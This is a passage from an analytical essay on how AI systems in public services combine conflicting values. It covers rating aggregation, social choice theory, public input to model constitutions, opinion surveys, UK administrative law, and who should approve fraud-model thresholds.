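Values can come from people's ratings as well as from past decisions. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) tested how much it matters who gives the ratings and how developers combine them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts related to gender, and collected 27,375 ratings of five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally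 aware than White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on different selections of these ratings. Training on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than training on men's, by 0.035 on their measure. The method of combining ratings made a bigger difference:

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity compared with the untrained models |
|---|---|
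| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Used the average | −0.229 |
| Used the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Used only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The rating scale also affected toxicity, which fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale and by 0.198 with a two-point scale. Most officials would regard these choices as clerical, and few contracts would mention them.

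Unanimous ratings probably did badly partly because they were so rare, which left little data to train on. But the amount of data cannot explain everything, since the average and the first person's rating each provide one label per answer, and the average worked much better. A more serious limitation is that this study of whose views should count used a single judge to measure success. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of all the results. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but a group whose idea of toxicity differs from those scores would look worse for that reason alone.

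The same choices arise when officials label files for a fraud model. If two of three caseworkers think a file needs investigation, a majority vote records it as a "yes", and the training data no longer shows that the case was doubtful. An auditor should ask who labelled the files and what happened when they disagreed. But the office should not preserve every disagreement when the law settles the question. If two of the three caseworkers have misread the statute, the office should correct them instead of preserving their view.

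### A register of contested values

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a way to record such differences when cities use AI to score streets or generate pictures of planned public spaces. The city would keep a "value register" that labels each criterion "benchmarkable" if people have negotiated a standard for it, "contested" if they still disagree, or "out of scope" if the system's data cannot show it. The register would also state when the city may average people's views, which groups' results it must report separately, and what would trigger a pause. A standing group of participants would update the register.

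The evidence comes from Montréal, where community organisations helped develop six criteria for public spaces, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. Participants compared pairs of generated images, and Mushkani used their preferences to adjust an image model. In a later workshop, 25 residents made 2,100 comparisons between the adjusted model and the original. They preferred the adjusted model in 700 comparisons and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. Residents therefore preferred the adjusted model in 33% of all comparisons, but a developer who ignored the neutral answers could report 70%.

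Mushkani treats a neutral answer as a sign that the pictures may not settle the question, so a high share of neutral answers should prompt a review or a discussion. Mushkani acknowledges that some residents may have been tired or have seen two similar pictures. The reported range for the neutral share, 50.2% to 54.5%, is also probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the comparisons were independent, although each resident made an average of 84. Even so, about half of the answers were neutral, which is far too many for a city to ignore.

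*The urban right to AI* (2026) reports that people in Mushkani's street studies agreed more about some visible features than about inclusivity. Talking in groups brought them closer on some criteria but not all.

Mushkani does not want cities to use the scores for enforcement, eligibility or decisions about individuals, so a benefits office could not adopt the system as it stands. But the three labels would be useful in an objective audit. For the late penalty, the entries might be:

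| Question | Label | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the form arrive late? | Benchmarkable | Let the software check the date |
| Is moving house a good excuse? | Contested | Set a rule openly and apply it to everyone |
| Did the applicant understand the reminder? | Out of scope for the form | Ask the applicant |

These labels add information that the four statuses of a value leave out. An office might set a limit to protect "good excuses" without agreeing on what the phrase means, in which case the limit protects whatever the developer took it to mean. Mushkani illustrates the register with an example of a road redesign but gives no results from a city that adopted it, so the register remains unproven.

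### Settling values by vote

Another proposal is to settle disagreements using social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. When language models are trained on human feedback, people usually choose between answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that when the choices come from different people, this process combines their preferences in a way that is hard to see and often flawed.

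In their example, 23 people rank three options. For the late penalty, the options could be charging everyone (A), waiving it for a first offence (B), and waiving it for a good excuse (C).

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The method discards the narrowest result, A's win over B, which leaves B in first place. Each option wins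 under one of the three rules, even though the voters' rankings are the same.

No rule avoids all such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no method of combining rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions unless one person's preferences always prevail. One condition is that if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group. Another is that the group's ranking of A and B does not depend on what people think of C. Designers have to give up one condition, usually the second.

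Rules also differ in how easily people can manipulate them. If three people honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The first person can lower the average to 4 by giving a 0, but cannot change the median of 6. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later work, including proofs that alignment methods violate desirable conditions in some circumstances.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking a jury to rank the answers and combining the rankings by an explicit rule before training. An auditor could then read the rule, which is an improvement on a hidden average. They also suggest that principles could vote instead of people. For example, Hood's three families could each rank several designs for a benefits office without a common unit. But Arrow's theorem applies to principles as well as people, and under majority rule frugality and resilience could outvote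 a claimant's right to a hearing. Such rights would have to limit what the vote can decide.

When people disagree strongly, developers could build a separate system for each group. Conitzer and colleagues note that this may not be feasible for a body like the US federal government, which may want one system for all its citizens. A penalty office also could not fairly apply a lenient system to people who believe in leniency and a strict one to everyone else.

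### Public input to a model's constitution

Some developers train models to follow a written list of principles, which they call a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let members of the public help to write one. A sample of 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275, and divided the participants into two groups by how they had voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agreed with it:

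GAC(*s*) = ∏ *P*(agree | *g*, *s*)

where GAC stands for group-aware consensus and the product covers every group *g*. If 90% of both groups agree, the score is 0.81. If 98% of one group and 60% of the other agree, it is only about 0.59, even if the first group is so large that 85% of all participants agree.

The researchers trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on the standard constitution of the AI company Anthropic. The first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The public can therefore contribute principles without making a model noticeably less capable.

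But Huang and colleagues made many of the choices themselves. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They set the cut-off for including a statement at a score of 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. They are open about these decisions and say there was no "true" reference point for the cut-off.

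*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring softens this by giving each opinion group a strong influence, but it protects only the groups it identifies. If benefit claimants make up 3% of the sample and are spread across both opinion groups, the other participants can outvote them on the rules that affect claimants most.

*Collective alignment* (2025) reports OpenAI's public consultation on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts, and their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the document. OpenAI turned some of the differences into proposals, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants, and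 it lists legitimacy and disagreement among the limitations. The 80% is an average over the chosen prompts, so it does not show whether the disagreements concerned matters that a minority cared about deeply.

### Preferences, law and office

These proposals draw their values from what people say they prefer. In public administration, values come mainly from the law, the duties of an office and professional standards, and officials often have to act against preferences, including their own. An official who dislikes a penalty still has to charge it if the law requires it. Suppose 96% of people in every opinion group agreed with a statement that suspected fraudsters should be denied a hearing. The statement would easily pass Huang and colleagues' cut-off, but the office would still have to give them one.

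Preferences can also miss duties that few people think about. A survey on how an AI model should handle benefit claims would probably produce statements about honesty and politeness, but is less likely to produce one about keeping records for an appeal in three years' time or paying people when the network is down. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) discusses a related distinction between "thin" preferences, such as clicks, and values that people can justify on reflection. Voting on principles is better than counting clicks, but quickly choosing "agree" still takes much less thought than making a reasoned judgement about a benefits system.

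However, law and professional duty are not enough. Laws contain phrases like "good excuse" that somebody has to interpret, and the public's view of what counts as one is relevant when an agency writes its policy. Lawful rules can also be unjust, as the Dutch recovery rule was, and asking parents about it might have exposed the problem years earlier. Professionals also overlook some values. The Danish organisations, for example, seldom mentioned legality in their statements of values. Public preferences are therefore most useful for finding missing values and setting general rules, before anyone applies those rules to a particular person.

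Asking people for their views also differs from giving them power. *Living constitutions* (2026) distinguishes processes that invite input from those that grant binding authority, and argues that settling conflicts between values requires a deliberative body with delegated authority. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that Anthropic's experiment proved public participation feasible, but that only democratic authorisation can make the principles legitimate. That standard is hard for a private company to meet. A government agency already answers to a parliament that can change its rules, but this helps only if the rules in the software are the ones parliament approved.

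LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment depends partly on whose interests count, and that the people a system affects may not be the ones who direct it. When an agency buys a general-purpose model, the people who helped set the model's principles also have influence. If a French benefits office used a model trained on the public constitution, 1,002 Americans would have influenced how the model treats French claimants. The office can write its own instructions, but the provider's principles may take priority. An auditor should test cases where the two conflict, such as when a claimant asks for help challenging the office's decision.

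## Who has the authority to rank public values

When a supplier's principles conflict with an office's instructions, a test can show which ones the model follows, but not which ones it should follow. Audits in general have the same limit. An auditor can establish that a benefits office gives up hearings to save money, and how much it saves, without settling whether the trade-off is acceptable. The public, officials, legislators and judges all have some claim to decide that. Suppliers have a weaker claim, but they often decide because nobody else has.

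### What Americans mind most

Bozeman's criteria help identify a public value failure, but they don't show which of two failures is worse. Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, tried to find out by measuring how strongly people object to each. In June 2019 they surveyed 1,460 American adults recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read one of eight short descriptions, assigned at random. Some described a local department that uses an algorithm to predict a child's risk of abuse or neglect. The others described a local court that uses one to predict whether a detainee will miss the trial, a prediction that affects who can go free without bail.

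In each setting, one version mentioned no problem. The other three each described one: the algorithm was biased, even the officials who relied on it could not see how it reached its recommendations, or people lost human contact with the service. Between 176 and 190 people read each version. They rated their feelings about the government's use of the algorithm, their trust in its decisions and its effect on the quality of services, all from −10 to 10. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much it would affect them personally. The table shows how each problem changed the average rating.

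| Problem described | Feelings | Trust | Quality | Personal impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 | −0.26 |
| Opacity | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 | −0.14 |
| Lost human contact | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 | −0.17 |

Schiff and colleagues summarise the effects as about a third of a standard deviation for bias and a quarter for opacity, but their detailed figures are slightly lower, at most 0.31 and 0.21. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that the average person who read about bias gave a rating at about the 38th percentile of those who read about no problem. For lost human contact, only the effect on feelings was statistically significant at the 5% level. Conservatives viewed the algorithms more favourably than liberals did, but the problems lowered both groups' ratings by similar amounts. The effects did not differ significantly between the child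 welfare and court settings.

The experiment is good evidence that people mind bias and opacity, but weaker evidence for the ranking. Bias lowered the quality rating by 0.53 points more than opacity did, but with groups of this size, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.7 points. Only the 0.85-point gap between bias and lost human contact is clearly larger than the margin of error. The order may also depend on how serious each description sounded. A slight bias might bother people less than a complete ban on speaking to an official. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that real failures vary in degree and that their results depend on the wording.

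### When people have to choose

People in that experiment could object to bias without giving anything up. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, required about 9,000 Americans to choose between decision-makers, comparing ten pairs each. The decision-makers were judges deciding on release before trial, bank managers deciding on loans, or algorithms doing either job. For each judge or court algorithm, participants saw how many defendants committed a crime after a mistaken release, and the percentages of White defendants and of minority defendants wrongly kept in jail. The researchers defined unfairness as the difference between those two percentages.

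| One percentage point more of | Change in the chance that participants chose the decision-maker |
|---|---|
| Crime after mistaken release | −1.1 points |
| Minority defendants wrongly jailed | −0.8 points |
| White defendants wrongly jailed | −0.6 points |
| Difference between the groups | −0.2 points |

Fairness came last, as it did for loans. Participants valued closing a 20-point gap between the groups about as much as reducing both groups' rates of wrongful jailing by 3 points. But they also showed concern for minorities by giving extra weight to wrongly jailed minority defendants. On these figures, a judge who wrongly jails 10% of White and 30% of minority defendants would be about as popular as one who wrongly jails 24% of each.

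When the researchers asked directly about priorities in the court setting, 26% of participants named fairness as the most important and 20% named avoiding wrongful detention, although their earlier choices had implied the opposite order. Participants may have wanted to give a respectable answer, or may support fairness more in principle than in practice. They also had to work out the difference between the groups themselves, and "crime rate" may have sounded more alarming than "false positive rate". An agency could cite the 2019 experiment to justify ranking fairness first, or Bansak and Paulson to justify ranking it last. Bansak and Paulson warn that policymakers still have to consider fairness for ethical and possibly legal reasons, whatever the public prefers on average.

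Support for explanations similarly falls when they mean less accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the early studies, participants rated how important it was that people could understand an AI system's decisions, even if the system was accurate. Their ratings were higher when the stakes were high, as in parole decisions, or when the system allocated something scarce. Participants then used a slider to choose between accuracy and explanation, and on average they preferred accuracy. High stakes and scarcity also strengthened this preference, though the effect was very small in a sample of 1,344 people.

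One end of the slider represented a system that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate", which few people would want. Agencies usually face smaller differences, such as the two percentage points between the Swedish employment service's neural network and its simpler linear model, and the slider does little to measure how people would weigh those. Nussberger and colleagues also suspect that they made accuracy more attractive by defining it as making fewer mistakes.

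People who have more time to think may rank accuracy and explanation differently in different services. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Some wanted explanations so that people could learn how to do better next time, which is a good reason to explain a rejected job application but is less relevant to reading a scan.

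Political agreement about fairness also depends on how researchers define it. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 Americans to choose between two algorithms for loans, insurance or healthcare. One applied the same rule to everyone and was more accurate, while the other treated qualified people from different groups more equally. Democrats tended to prefer more equal results and Republicans more accuracy, and support for the more equal algorithm fell sharply as its accuracy fell. Liberals and conservatives in the 2019 experiment may have agreed that bias is bad while disagreeing about what counts as bias.

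### Does disapproval show what government owes?

Schiff and colleagues call public opinion "arguably the most important arbiter" of whether a public value failure has occurred. Opinion is relevant because Bozeman defines public values by a consensus about rights and obligations. But a consensus about what government owes people is different from their average reaction to a paragraph about an algorithm. Respondents reacted weakly to the loss of human contact, but that would not entitle an office to abolish a hearing that the law guarantees.

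An average may also misrepresent the people whom a service affects most. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI systems that decide benefit claims faster but wrongly reject more of them. To get decisions a week sooner, American participants would accept an average of 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections, and British participants 5 points more. Claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in the American sample and 5.7 in the British one.

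These differences are modest, but a national average mostly hides them. About a fifth of the American sample were claimants, so the overall average was only 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. Asking non-claimants to imagine being claimants does not solve the problem. They overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the American sample and 4.2 in the British one, even though the researchers paid British participants for accurate guesses. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct. In a further American experiment, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, which suggests one reason for the disagreement.

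If the 2.4 points refer to all applicants, an office with 100,000 applicants would wrongly refuse 2,400 more of them to save everyone a week. Each of the 2,400 has a legal right to the benefit, even if other people would prefer faster decisions. Public approval is also a poor test of whether the office should offer appeals. Dong and colleagues found that telling British participants about a way to challenge a rejection made no clear difference to their willingness to let AI decide. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a Belgian experiment suggesting that human involvement and appeals could improve people's views of such systems. An agency owes people an appeal even if the British result is more typical.

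Opinion research is more useful when the law leaves a real choice and people have had time to consider it. Issues in Science and Technology's *What Do We Want From AI?* recommends methods that let citizens learn about a technology and discuss it, because considered positions change less quickly. How participants are recruited also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Value Evidence for Public Value Outcomes* warns that advocacy groups, consultants and businesses dominate ordinary public comment periods in the United States. A benefits office that relied on written comments might hear from more software companies than claimants.

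The public can also decide directly, through a referendum. In 2020 Californians rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after opponents spent about $10 million on a campaign that described the algorithms as discriminatory. A referendum has an authority that surveys lack, but it combines several questions in one vote. People who liked cash bail and people who feared biased algorithms would both have voted no, so the result does not show how voters ranked fairness against other values.

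### Officials and the process of adoption

Officials know more than most voters about what happens when a payment stops, and somebody has to make the hundreds of small decisions that no law covers. But officials' priorities can change as they make these decisions. In *Getting the Priorities Straight*, Oostvogel, Young and Klievink used fieldwork, interviews and documents to study the adoption of AI in the radiology department of a Dutch academic hospital, between the decision to adopt it and its being put into use. They found that public values and the adoption process influenced each other. Staff had to balance values that matter in themselves with values that serve other ends, and the top-down decision to adopt AI affected how people perceived the values at stake.

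This is one department, so it can't show how often priorities change in this way. But the timing matters for auditors. Suppose a hospital decides to buy AI to detect more illness, then spends a year working out how to connect the software to its records. By the end, meetings may be about the connection and staff may be judging the project by whether it works, though nobody decided that this matters more than detecting illness. An auditor who read only the original decision would miss the change, and one who arrived at the launch might mistake the later priorities for the original ones. Oostvogel and colleagues also stress that public organisations need to safeguard public values when they work with private partners.

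Officials' authority to rank values comes from the law and from the ministers they answer to. They can use it only if they know they are making a choice, and they sometimes attribute that choice to software. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case in which administrators received Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula written by hand.

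### What British courts can require

Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Illingworth (2026) reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that its caseworkers now receive an AI-written summary with each referral, in about 1,200 cases a month. The service has published no figure for the summaries' accuracy. A caseworker still makes the decision, which matters legally.

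Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection rules has required safeguards for significant decisions that use personal data and rely solely on automated processing. People must be told about such a decision and be able to comment on it, have a person step in, and challenge the result. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the decision. Participants in one of Nussberger's studies would probably find this distinction odd, because they rated explanations as roughly equally important for systems that recommend and systems that decide.

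The gap would matter less if people reliably corrected bad recommendations. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this in an online experiment with 292 people. Participants were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations, but they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. An online prediction task is much simpler than a barring decision, and trained caseworkers may do better. Still, Dutch tax officials rarely corrected the selections they reviewed in the childcare benefits scandal.

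Huq argues that an older legal duty can cover part of the gap. In the 1970s, a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its selective grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, since teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to follow the plan. The case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, where Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

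The minister had to decide whether the council was acting unreasonably, not whether its selection procedure would be satisfactory. The minister also had not found out whether the council could carry out a reasonable selection without the teachers' help. Huq applies the same duty to AI. An official who relies heavily on a system's recommendation should check the facts of the case and find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much the official needs to find out depends on the statute and on how much the decision relies on the system.

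Asking whether an official's inquiry was adequate could help to expose a bad objective. Suppose an office may suspend a payment only if it has good reason to think that the claimant is not entitled to it, and a model scores claims by their resemblance to past refusals. A high score indicates that the claim looks like others that colleagues refused, but not whether this claimant is entitled to the payment. An official who suspended the payment because of the score, without asking what it meant, would have trouble showing that the inquiry was adequate.

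But the duty is limited. Public authorities have wide freedom to decide how much to investigate, and courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig argues that courts should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the existing standard can already be this demanding, because information about an AI system becomes central when an authority relies on that system. Even on Craig's view, the duty concerns what officials know. If an official knew how many innocent claimants a threshold would affect and kept it anyway, a court would need another legal ground to object. Courts also act only when somebody brings a case, which is unlikely if people do not know that AI was involved.

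The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI in Britain "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the others, so some people cannot get redress. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also found that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use AI, which are often less able to identify the risks. A public body may therefore be responsible for the effects of a choice that its supplier made.

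### Suppliers by default

Suppliers can rank values without meaning to, for example by leaving a setting at its default. Suppose a model gives each claim a probability *p* of being fraudulent, and the office investigates when *p* is above a threshold *t*. If a wrongful investigation does harm *w* and a missed fraud does harm *m*, the total expected harm is lowest when

*t* = *w* / (*w* + *m*).

A default threshold of 0.5 is right only if wrongly investigating someone is as bad as missing a fraud. If Parliament thought a wrongful investigation was nine times as bad, the threshold should be 0.9. A supplier that leaves the setting at 0.5 is treating the two errors as equally bad, even if its engineers saw the setting as a purely technical choice.

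The same applies to a city that builds its own model. Amsterdam investigated applicants who scored above 0.56. On the rough estimate given earlier, an investigation at that score may have had only about a 9% chance of being justified. In that case, the city was acting as if missing a case were ten times as bad as investigating someone wrongly. A city that wanted to protect vulnerable people is unlikely to have chosen that ratio deliberately.

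Suppliers also have interests of their own. Tovmasyan, Weinstein and Mittelstadt, who recruited 185 developers for their research, note in *Values tensions and values tradeoffs in the development of healthcare artificial intelligence* that fairness and transparency may clash with profit. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in seven countries, including Brazil, China, Germany and the United States, in which people tended to prefer public oversight to private self-regulation. The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so it is only indirect evidence about benefits offices.

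*Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) argues that governments should decide openly how to rank public values. It uses the term "governance-by-design" for deliberately building values or policies into technology. Private engineers make many of the detailed choices, and policymakers often lack the technical knowledge to notice them. Governments also lack a place to discuss whether technology should enforce a value and, if so, which value should come first. Once a choice is built into a technical system, the public can't easily see or challenge it.

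They propose giving priority to human and public rights, making sure regulators have enough authority and expertise, and keeping policymaking public. They also advise designers to leave values adjustable where possible. Their examples come from the Biden administration, which hired technical staff, left authority with agencies that knew their own fields, and asked for public participation throughout a system's life. For a benefits office, this would mean discussing the threshold with claimants before signing a contract, with someone present who can explain what setting it at 0.5 implies.

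The approach requires agencies to have staff and time, and a small council that buys a finished product may have neither. Executive guidance also lasts only as long as an administration supports it. Even so, an agency has more influence over a supplier before it signs a contract than after, so a council that can hold only one discussion of the threshold should do so before signing.

### Is choosing an objective making policy?

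The argument for political control of objectives goes further than a call for openness:

1. When values conflict, the objective given to an AI system affects whose interests come first.
2. Decisions about whose interests come first in a public service are policy.
3. In a democracy, policy needs authority from people whom citizens can hold to account.
4. Suppliers and auditors do not have that authority, and officials have only as much as the law gives them.
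5. Therefore, a legislature, or somebody it has authorised, must approve the objective.

The second step of the argument is too broad. Nearly every administrative decision affects somebody's interests, even the order in which an office opens its post, and no parliament could approve them all. The argument works better if it covers only objectives that put an entitlement at risk or apply the same trade-off between values to large numbers of people. That includes a threshold for fraud investigations, but usually not the choice between two equally accurate types of model.

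Legislators could reply that they often leave these choices vague on purpose. Members who disagree about late penalties can still vote for a law that waives them for a "good excuse". They cannot foresee every excuse, and the phrase lets officials adjust as circumstances change. If the law had to specify a weight for each value, the members might never agree, or the weights they chose might be out of date within a year. Mulligan and Bamberger similarly advise keeping values adjustable.

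This is a good reason not to write weights into statutes, but it does not justify letting a supplier choose them. Under a vague law, an official considers the particular case, hears the person's reasons and gives an answer that the person can appeal, whereas software that applies a fixed weight decides every case in advance. If legislators chose the phrase "good excuse" so that officials could use judgement, a model that rejects every excuse not on a list defeats their purpose, even if the wording of the law does not forbid it. The office could instead let the software handle clear cases and send the rest to officials.

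Legislators can also delegate the choice to a minister, who can set a threshold, publish the reasons and change it later. This satisfies the argument if the minister knows what the number means. In the fraud example, the decisions might be divided like this:

| Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| Whether claimants have a right to a hearing before suspension | The legislature |
| How much worse a wrongful investigation is than a missed fraud | A minister, in public, after hearing from claimants |
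| Which model to use within those limits | Officials, with technical advice |
| Whether a particular suspension was lawful | A tribunal or court |

An objective can have political approval and still be unlawful or unfair. Australian ministers approved Robodebt, and the Dutch parliament shared the blame for the childcare benefits scandal. Majorities can neglect people on benefits as easily as officials can, so rights and courts have to limit what a minister may choose. But when a minister approves an objective, there is at least someone who has to defend it, and voters can remove a minister more easily than they can change a default setting.

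The approval should cover the threshold as well as the general aim. If a supplier's update lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, the office goes from treating a wrongful investigation as nine times as bad as a missed fraud to treating it as four times as bad. That decision belongs to the minister, even if the supplier describes the update as routine maintenance.
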